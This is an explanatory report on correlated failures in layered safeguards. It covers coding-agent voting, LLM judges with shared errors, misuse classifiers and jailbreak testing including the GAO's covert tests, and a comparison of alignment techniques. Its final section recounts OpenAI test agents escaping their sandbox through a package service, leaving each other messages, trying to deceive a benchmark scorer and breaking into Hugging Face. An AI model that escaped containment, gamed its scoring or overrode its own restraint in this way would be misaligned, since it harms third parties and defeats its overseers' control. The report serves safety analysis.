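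On a million random cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 cases, 3.7 times the 115 expected if they failed independently. One very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for about three-quarters of those 115 expected cases and makes the excess look small. The gap between this ratio and the students' tenfold excess is therefore not evidence that AI agents make more varied mistakes than people. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, Ron and colleagues found 419 joint failures, when fewer than 3 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

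Those 419 cases appear in all three languages and come mainly from one mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For a flat triangle with a base of 10 and a height of 1, that circle has a radius of 13, but a radius of 5 is enough to cover the points. Another disagreement arose because the specification left open how to measure certain angles, so a "failure" there partly means that the program implemented a different interpretation of an ambiguous sentence than the reference program did.

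Ron and colleagues then let every possible group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Independent failures would have brought it below 1. The published figures fit a simple explanation, in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 cases. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 5,406 contain at least two of these 18, and a vote in such a group fails on all 419. That gives an average of

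5,406 × 419 / 17,296 ≈ 131

which is nearly the whole of what remains.

In 11,844 groups, or 68%, the vote never failed. But 10,296 of them contain at least two programs that never failed on their own, so these groups succeeded because their programs were good. The clearest benefit of voting was protection against accidentally picking a bad program. No group failed more than 419 times, whereas the worst single program failed 25 times as often. Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The result supports using several versions when nobody knows which one is good, but it is weaker evidence that voting protects against mistakes that many models make.

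Results from a single specification, which researchers have used since the 1980s, can't show how typical this is. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. The researchers gave each model three types of instructions: a direct request, a request to reason step by step first, and a request for an unconventional solution. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests and compared the rest on about 30 tests per problem.

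If two programs that fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests fail independently, they should share FᵢFⱼ/T failures on average. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more than that, and on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed numbers, 72% did. This baseline assumes that all tests of one kind are equally hard. Part of the excess may therefore come from differences in difficulty between tests (Eckhardt and Lee's variance term), which would have this effect even if the models had nothing in common except the task.

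The practical effect of voting was small. A single program solved a problem completely with probability 0.88, a vote among three with probability 0.90 and a vote among five with probability 0.91. Nogueira and colleagues divided the actual gain by the gain that independence would have allowed, which gave 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. The choice of models mattered most:

| Members of a group of three | Share of the possible gain |
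|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 |
| Different models | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 |
| Same type of instructions | 0.41 |
| Different types of instructions | 0.44 |

Asking one model the same question in several ways is therefore a poor way to get a second opinion. The most complementary pair, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 in groups of three. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone and 0.97 in its strongest pairing.

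Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same error. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's values were arranged. Programs that fail in different patterns can therefore still share a misunderstanding.

The contest problems had exact specifications and a single correct answer, so the models had little chance to misread ambiguous instructions in the same way. However, Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that nearly all models solved or nearly all failed, and they did not test the largest models of the time. The figure of 0.44 applies to these models on these problems and may be quite different for other models or tasks.

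### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade or supervise another. This is a safeguard only if the checking model detects the other's errors, and it may miss errors that it would also make.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public collections of test results and on a job-applicant screening task. Their main measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On one collection, the rate was 60%. If two models picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time. Some agreement above that rate is expected, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who take such tests also tend to fall for the same ones.

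The measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong in the first place. Suppose that a model answers 10% of four-option questions wrongly and that its judge, answering by itself, would also get 10% wrong. The judge approves a wrong answer if it would have given that answer too. With independent and random errors, this happens on 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3, or 0.33% of questions. Now suppose that the judge is wrong on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong, and that they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The judge then approves wrong answers on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3% of questions, nine times as many. (All the figures except the 60% are invented for the example.)

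Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers both effects. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. The researchers therefore calculated

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. The result is 0 for models that agree no more than this and 1 for models that always agree. For example, two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly should agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3 ≈ 65% of them. If they agree on 79%, the score is about 0.39. The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, which reveals similarities that their final answers can hide.

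Goel and colleagues used this measure and found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. They also found that a strong model learned more from a weaker model's labels when the two models had different knowledge.

In both studies, more capable models made more similar errors. Kim and colleagues saw this even among models from different companies with different designs. Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that the stronger models they tested had more distinctive failures. The studies used different sets of models and different tasks, with some models writing programs and others choosing among fixed answers. Mistakes in an answer key could also contribute to the trend toward similar errors, because two models that both gave the truly correct answer would be counted as sharing an error. Given this disagreement, a developer can't assume that similarity rises or falls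 with capability for the task at hand. It has to measure the particular pair of models on examples of the work that the judge will check.

### What redundancy still gives

The gain from voting has varied widely, even among similar programs. The table compares failures per million cases for the average single program and the average vote among three programs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated the figures for the two older experiments in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*.

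| Programs | One program | Majority of three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson's students | 698 | 37 | 19 times |
| NASA, one sensor already broken | 38 | 18 | 2 times |
| NASA, one sensor broken and another failing | 6,387 | 100 | 64 times |
| AI coding agents | 387 | 131 | 3 times |

If the students' programs had failed independently, voting would have improved on a single program by a factor of about 650. The actual factor of 19 is still large, but whether it justifies writing three programs depends on what else the money could buy. Knight and Leveson complained that hardly any experiment had compared voting with better testing or formal proof.

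The software researcher Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three ordinary programs would usually beat one excellent program, and that this advantage would grow as programs improved. Littlewood and colleagues tested the second claim by removing the worst programs from Knight and Leveson's data. The improvement from voting fell from 19 times to 7 when they left out the four worst, then rose to 59 when they left out ten. In the NASA data, voting helped least where single programs were most reliable. Better programs can therefore make voting either more or less useful. One reason is that debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off.

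*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review by the same three researchers, concludes that using several versions of a program clearly brings some benefit, but that experts disagree about how much. Testing can measure the benefit for a system that fails once in a thousand cases, but Butler and Finelli's calculations show that it cannot do so for very reliable systems.

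Safeguard layers have an advantage over voting programs if each layer can stop the harm alone. If 60% of possible checkers would miss a harmful action, a majority vote among three of them fails with probability 0.648. If one flag is enough to block the action, the safeguard fails only when all three miss it, which has probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Adding a checker then can't let more harm through, as long as it doesn't change how the others work, but it does lead to more false alarms. Three checkers that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless actions could block up to 3% of them.

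Under Eckhardt and Lee's model, n such checkers all fail with probability E[θⁿ]. In the earlier example, where 1% of inputs each fool a tenth of checkers, one checker fails on 1 input in 1,000, two fail together on 1 in 10,000, and three on 1 in 100,000. Each added checker cuts the failure rate by a factor of 10, compared with 1,000 if the checkers failed independently. But if 1 input in 50,000 fools every checker of that kind, adding more can never bring the failure rate below 1 in 50,000.

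To get below such a floor, a developer needs a safeguard that fails on different inputs. A judge from another company may qualify, but the results on shared errors are a reason to test it first on the cases that the existing judge missed. Safety training methods may also share weaknesses. A block on internet access does not depend on interpreting what an AI agent is trying to do, so a false explanation that would persuade two language models has no effect on it, although the agent may still find a way around the block.

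## Classifiers and monitors around deployed AI models

Most safeguards around a deployed chatbot have to judge what a user wants, and many of them are language models, which tend to make the same errors. Developers pay people to try to break these safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic in which paid testers found about one serious weakness per 114,000 queries. Yet in spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, obtained attack plans from four leading chatbots in less than 12 hours each (*Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, GAO, 2026).

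These results are compatible because the tests covered different models and harms, and because a low failure rate per query gives little protection against someone who can send many queries.

### The layers and their false alarms

Classifiers check a model's inputs and outputs from outside, separately from the refusal training built into the model. Anthropic's older system used one classifier for the user's requests and another for the model's answers, and the second evaluated each answer without access to the request. The company's newer "exchange classifier" evaluates the answer together with the request while the model is still writing, so it can stop an answer halfway. Anthropic also uses linear probes, small formulas that score the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. They require almost no extra computation because the model already produces that activity.

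Other layers monitor accounts over time. In a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*, OpenAI said it uses "monitoring, human review and enforcement" against misuse.

A developer can make any classifier catch more attacks by letting it block more innocent requests, so a failure rate means little without the false-alarm rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's first version refused an extra 0.38% of a random sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues' latest version flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a test where it wasn't allowed to block anything.

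Fewer false alarms also help the people who review the flags. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon, and the classifier catches 90 of those. (These numbers are invented.) If the classifier flags 0.05% of exchanges, reviewers receive 5,000 flags a day, and about 1 in 56 is real. If it flags 0.38%, they receive 38,000, and about 1 in 420 is real. A tired reviewer could easily dismiss a real attempt along with the false alarms.

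Anthropic now runs its classifiers in a cascade to save computing power. The first classifier uses little computing power and reads everything. It passes the suspicious part, about 10% of traffic in one version, to a more accurate classifier that decides whether to block. Like a monitor and the staff who respond to its alarms, the two classifiers form a single layer, which misses a harmful exchange if either of them does. The cascade also raises fewer false alarms, because both classifiers have to be wrong before it blocks an innocent exchange. Cunningham and colleagues limited the number of missed attacks by making the first classifier sensitive enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collection.

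### What Anthropic's testers counted

Anthropic gave its testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and asked them to find a single approach that would make the model answer all of them. Language models graded the answers against a list of details. An answer counted as harmful if it contained at least half as many of these details as the answer from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues call an approach a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions.

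| Safeguards | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 1 in 53,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 in 113,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 1 in 114,000 |

The researchers set the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They set the second stage of the cascade to flag the same share when used alone. The latest system, which adds probes, had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities in more than 1,700 hours of testing. No attack on it produced answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

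These rates measure how hard it is to find a way past the safeguards, given these testers and payments. They are not probabilities of failure on demand, because they don't show what share of harmful requests gets through. A tester may send thousands of queries while working out an approach, and an approach that works succeeds on at least six of the eight questions.

The differences between the systems are also less certain than they look. If the exchange classifier were as vulnerable as the older system, it would still have about a 1 in 4 chance of doing this well. The cascade's five vulnerabilities are better evidence of improvement, but Anthropic had changed the questions and payments by then.

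Cunningham and colleagues also report that testers found four approaches that got the older system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, after an average of 27 hours of work. They found one such approach against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. No participant in the bounty programme found an approach that got the cascade to answer all eight questions in nearly full detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal attacks on the cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools, so the bounty results alone would have made it seem safer than it was.

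### Whether the layers fail together

The testers attacked the complete system, so a successful approach had to get past both the model's own refusals and the classifiers. Anthropic's counts are therefore counts of joint failures. Engineers often have to start from a separate failure rate for each layer and assume independence to combine them, which these counts make unnecessary. But the counts don't show what each layer contributed. The classifiers could be stopping nearly all the attacks that fail, in which case better refusal training would hardly change the total. Cunningham and colleagues lean towards this view, citing earlier evidence that overall robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

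To measure the layers separately, a developer would have to record which layers missed each attack. Of the attacks that the model fails to refuse, the share that the classifiers also miss is P(B given A) in the general rule. Neither Anthropic's counts nor the outside tests below provide this number.

Some evidence suggests that different classifiers miss different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with separate classifier models on a fixed collection of attacks. The two seemed to detect different signs of harm, and combining them could protect better than using either alone. Littlewood and Miller's covariance describes this kind of diversity. The result might not hold for attacks that people develop against the combination, and Anthropic builds its larger classifiers from Claude models, the same family as the models they guard.

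### An outside comparison

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares several companies' safeguards using the same method. The researchers collected 67 techniques for getting past safeguards, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

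In the week of 13 July 2026, 63 of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the experts' 500 combinations, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

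The comparison shows how much a failure rate depends on who is attacking. For Gemini, 1.8% of the random combinations worked, compared with 46% of the experts'. The experts did well in largely the same fields as random search, so they seem to have exploited the same weaknesses more effectively.

By the rule of three, no success in 1,000 random combinations implies that fewer than about 0.3% of combinations work, assuming a fair sample. With 100 million combinations, 300,000 could still work. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and they stress that passing their tests doesn't guarantee security. Still, it matters that no attack using publicly known techniques succeeded in these tests, since two competitors failed hundreds of times.

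A good result in one field or version may not carry over to another. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four fields.

The leaderboard ranks models only by their resistance to attack. A model that refused every question about chemistry or computer security would also rank well, so a buyer would need the false-alarm rates too. The buyer can't assume that Anthropic's 0.05% rate applies to these models, because it is for one set of classifiers on one company's traffic.

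### The GAO's covert tests

GAO tested whether an investigator could get a usable attack plan from an ordinary chatbot. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios, a home-made bomb intended to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic damage. It picked the four most used platforms as of April 2026, which were Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, and randomly assigned two to each scenario. The companies did not know about the tests. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*, the investigators used the consumer versions available that spring: Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

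The agency calls the platforms A to D and does not reveal which is which. All four suggested a method of attack and specific targets in a major US city. Three also suggested when to attack, although one of them named only a season. Investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the information sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. It still contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date that did not match a scheduled event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*.

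Safeguards reacted on all four platforms, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them every time. The tests show that the layers on each platform, in its spring 2026 version, could fail together when skilled people had up to half a day. They don't give a failure rate, because there was only one test per platform and scenario. The four tests were also not a fair sample of similar attempts, since the GAO chose the scenarios, the investigators and the techniques. Even if they had been, a true success rate of 50% would still produce four successes out of four 1 time in 16.

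The tests can't rank the companies either, because a platform that faced the bomb scenario may have had a harder or easier task than one that faced the grid scenario. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* notes that the GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one moment, were too few for statistical significance and did not support comparisons.

Anthropic also objected that nobody had measured what the investigators could have achieved without a chatbot. The investigators had used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and OpenAI asked which details had come from ChatGPT. In its summary, GAO acknowledges that the information was not new but says the platforms put it together within hours instead of weeks or months. GAO did not test that comparison and told Anthropic that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope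 of its work. The tests are good evidence that the safeguards failed, but weaker evidence of how much that failure would help an attacker.

The companies described the same events more favourably. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, Kevin Walsh of the GAO said that one company had looked at more than 300 of the prompts and classed a third of the replies as harmless, a third as refusals and a third as redirections towards something safer. OpenAI said that three responses had fallen short of its policies, and IBTimes UK reported that the company had reviewed 325. If the three were among the 325, ChatGPT failed on 0.9% of responses by OpenAI's own standard, while the GAO counted the platform as having failed outright. Both assessments can be right, because an attacker needs only a few useful answers.

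### What happens when someone can retry

Let p be the probability that a safeguard fails on one attempt. If attempts are independent, the probability of at least one failure in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A layer that fails on 1 attempt in 1,000 has a 9.5% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts, 50% in 693, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in about 3,000. For a layer that fails on 3 attempts in 325, the same calculation gives a 95% chance of at least one failure in 325 attempts.

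People lose almost nothing when a safeguard blocks their request, and they can immediately try again with a slightly different one. A safeguard can therefore face thousands of demands from one person in a short time. Industrial safeguards rarely face this problem. When a shut-off valve stops a fuel tank from overflowing, for example, there is usually nobody looking for a way past the valve.

The independence assumption can mislead in both directions. Suppose that 1 user in 100 is skilled enough to get past the safeguard on a tenth of attempts and the other 99 never can. The average failure rate is 1 in 1,000, but after 1,000 attempts each, only about 1% of users will have succeeded, compared with 63% if all users were alike. The skilled users need only about ten attempts on average. Because the average rate is the same in both cases, a developer would need results per user to tell them apart.

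The formula understates the risk because someone who sees which requests fail can improve the next one, so p rises with practice. If someone publishes an approach that works on most questions, p can jump for everyone at once. This is a common-cause failure across users, and tests for universal jailbreaks are meant to find such approaches.

Detection helps because it limits the number of attempts. Suppose that after each blocked attempt, the developer bans the account with probability b before the user can try again. The user then succeeds before being banned with probability

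p / (p + (1 − p)b)

The table gives this probability for p = 1 in 1,000, and the chance that someone with ten accounts succeeds on at least one.

| Blocked attempts that lead to a ban | One account | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 61% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

Even a monitor that catches 1 blocked attempt in 10 reduces the chance of success on one account to 1% with the same classifier. But this benefit lasts only while banned people find it hard to return. A person with 100 accounts again gets about 1,000 attempts, which raises the chance back to 63% in the middle row.

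False alarms limit how readily a developer can ban people. If a classifier flags 0.05% of innocent exchanges at random, a user with ten such exchanges a day has an 84% chance of at least one flag within a year. A developer that banned users at the first flag would soon lose many regular customers. In practice, flags probably fall more often on certain people, such as chemists, so most users would face fewer false alarms, but automatic bans would be even less fair to those affected. Developers therefore need further evidence or a human decision before banning someone, and both take time.

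In the GAO's tests, one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the conversations, and the auditors could not tell whether a safeguard or an error was responsible. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* adds that the two platforms in the grid scenario removed information they had already provided. A ban or deletion after someone has read an answer comes too late to withhold it, but it can still prevent further help, and it gives the developer an example to use in repairing the safeguard.

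A company may also monitor some accounts less closely than others. SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, told the GAO that the paid US accounts used in the tests had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones, and that it considers such differences in its moderation. A platform's failure rate can therefore depend on the tester's type of account as well as the request.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk for a whole misuse attempt instead of a single query. It simulates many attempts, with each user's chance of success growing over time. It also simulates what happens after someone publishes an attack that defeats the safeguards, treating the assistant as if it had none and assuming that users try as often as they did before. That assumption about users seems optimistic, because a published attack might draw in people who would otherwise not have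 tried.

### Dung and Mai's comparison

Tests like these don't show how safeguards would fail with far more capable AI systems, which nobody can test yet. Dung and Mai tried to compare safety techniques by reasoning about what conditions might make each fail. They covered training methods and similar ways of making the model itself safe. They deliberately left out monitoring, although they consider it a promising additional layer because it is so different from the techniques they compared.

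Four of the seven techniques rely on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI model gives the ratings. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the imperfect judgements of a weaker supervisor. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

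Representation engineering finds patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. Iterated amplification has a person break hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

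Dung and Mai then asked whether each technique might fail under seven conditions:

- Developers are unwilling to accept its cost, mainly in lost performance.
- AI capabilities grow extremely high or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general ("emergent misalignment").
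- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- What a model learns in safety training carries over to new situations in a dangerous way.

In the table, "yes" means that the technique may fail under the condition and a question mark means that the answer is unclear.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Pretence | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
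| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The first three techniques are cheap, fit easily into current training and share nearly all their weaknesses. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same weaknesses, and RLHF differs only on collusion. Together, the three probably amount to little more than one layer. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses, but Dung and Mai expect companies to avoid them because of their cost. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which share only the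 last condition, but nobody has shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art model.

Dung and Mai's table records theoretical judgements, and they call the analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure under a condition is not negligible, so it could stand for 1% or 90%. Two techniques with the same "yes" might fail on different occasions, and the table doesn't indicate how likely each condition is. The first column differs from the rest because a high cost makes developers less likely to use a technique but doesn't make the technique fail when they do use it. Some entries are debatable even by Dung and Mai's own account. For example, in the table they rate iterated amplification as not prone to pretence or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both.

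In at least one experiment, several training techniques failed together. Dung and Mai cite work from 2024 in which researchers gave a model a hidden "backdoor" that made it misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared in its input. RLHF, training on examples of good behaviour and training against attacks did not remove it, even in combination. This fits the pattern in the table, although a deliberately planted backdoor may be harder to remove than a flaw that arises by itself.

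Such a table or a set of test results may not show whether safeguards will fail independently in use, because an intelligent adversary can create correlations. The tsunami at Fukushima hit the shared weakness in the basements by chance, but people who attack a chatbot search for shared weaknesses. Suppose two classifiers each miss 1 harmful request in 100, and their misses are independent across a broad test set, so both miss the same request 1 time in 10,000. Someone who learns to recognise the requests that both miss, and sends only those, will get past both classifiers nearly every time, although neither classifier has changed. The independence measured in the test applied only to the mix of requests in the test set.

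The adversary could also be the AI model itself. Dung and Mai's conditions of pretence and collusion describe systems that work against their safeguards, but in the table they treat these like the other conditions, as things that may or may not arise. A capable model that wanted to avoid correction might look for a weakness its safeguards share. The one weakness that debate and representation engineering share would then matter more than the number of "no" entries suggests.

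Diversity still helps despite this objection, because an adversary has fewer ways to defeat two different safeguards at once and will usually need longer to find one. The extra attempts give a monitor more chances to notice them. Suppose a second, different classifier cuts the chance of success per attempt from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and 1% of blocked attempts lead to a ban. The chance of success on one account then falls from 9.1% to 1.0%, the same gain as making the monitor ten times more likely to react.

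## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent here is one copy of a model working on a task by itself, with tools such as a command line.) OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and about 700 of the agents in the test attacked Hugging Face. The testers and auditors who got past chatbot safeguards had been told to try, but nobody had told these agents to attack the company. OpenAI had placed several layers of safeguards around the test, but there was a way around the main ones through one software service. Some OpenAI staff had seen warnings since May, but OpenAI discovered its role only a week after the attack ended.

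Two reports on the incident appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second examines about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the safeguards worked, so most of what is known about them comes from OpenAI.

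### What OpenAI was testing

The test used a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

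OpenAI's products have classifiers that block hacking requests and a system prompt (standing instructions) that tells the model to stay within bounds. Customers of its coding tool, Codex, can also have a second model review risky actions before they run. OpenAI used none of these safeguards in the test because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Within hours, agents found a way to produce flags without solving the tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained a flag and to reject any shortcut. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have just submitted the flags. Instead they looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues conclude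 that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

### The state of each layer

| Layer | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Production classifiers, system prompt and action review | OpenAI left them out of the test | Absent |
| The models' own restraint | Agents noted that the attack was out of bounds, and nearly all continued | Overridden |
| Sandbox | Agents broke out of it, and also found a way around it | Bypassed |
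| Network controls | They blocked direct internet access, but not a route through a shared service | Bypassed |
| Separation between agents | Agents could leave messages for one another in the same service | Bypassed |
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning | It covered mainly coding work inside OpenAI, not research runs | Largely absent |
| Security alerts | Two came before the attack, and the next one six days after it | Late |
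| OpenAI's responders | They let one run continue, then repaired the service and restarted the tests | Warning ignored, then partly heeded |
| Hugging Face's defences | They detected the intruders, who already had wide access | Late |

The models' restraint was the only layer that did not depend on OpenAI's computer systems, but more than 90% of the agents active on the message board as the attack began joined in. Some agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a private dataset. An automated search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so.

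Training had weakened this layer. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around their environment when the proper tools did not work. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program gained access to the original, copied it and received full credit. During one of the training runs behind the research model, attempts to probe systems outside the task became more frequent.

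The agents reached the internet on 8 July, a day before the first sandbox breakout that OpenAI records. They did so through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. The agents needed packages for their work, so the sandbox and the network controls both let them contact Artifactory. Artifactory could contact the outside world, and the agents found flaws that let them use it as a relay.

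Hugging Face's defences belonged to another company and were unrelated to Artifactory. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model separated security signals from everyday noise, and a combination of these signals revealed the break-in. The company's forensic timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions up to the afternoon of 13 July. By then the agents had been extracting internal data for more than two days, had run commands on 41 production machines and had copied four private code repositories.

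The agents needed less than 13 hours to get from a single machine to administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. A monitor that detects every attack within a day could still catch one this fast too late. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

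Hugging Face's response was only part of what limited the damage. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. The investigators could not find out why. Activity had already dropped sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, so the record doesn't show how well its defences would have held against the full group.

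### Four warnings

Agents had begun leaving one another messages in Artifactory on 12 May, when one asked for a missing file. By 26 May they had used the service to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. OpenAI's report doesn't mention any action in response. Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated research run used leaked access tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI knew about the escapes in late May. At least one team did, but the report doesn't show that anyone who could have stopped the runs learned what the team had noticed.

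On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security tool reported agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way through the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The third warning came on 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the service. This time responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had taken control of Artifactory. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and told its maker, JFrog. A rebuilt service went online early on 6 July, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Within 47 hours of the rebuild, agents had used a different flaw to get back on the internet.

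The responders to this precursor were quick and technically competent, but they treated the problem as a fault in one piece of software. The leaders of incident response did not know about the message board or did not see its importance, although the responders in June had described it. Similarly, the operations manager at the Buncefield fuel depot did not know how often the gauge had been sticking, although the supervisors under him did.

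OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But an earlier response might not have prevented the attack, because the agents found another way out even after the company stopped and repaired the service on 5 July. To prevent the attack, someone would also have had to ask why the agents kept looking for ways out, and keep the tests closed until they had an answer.

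The fourth alert came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, when the security tool detected unusual use of Artifactory's accounts. The alert was about a new attack on OpenAI's own systems, and nobody connected it with Hugging Face at first. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert.

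Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Two of these credentials matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened.

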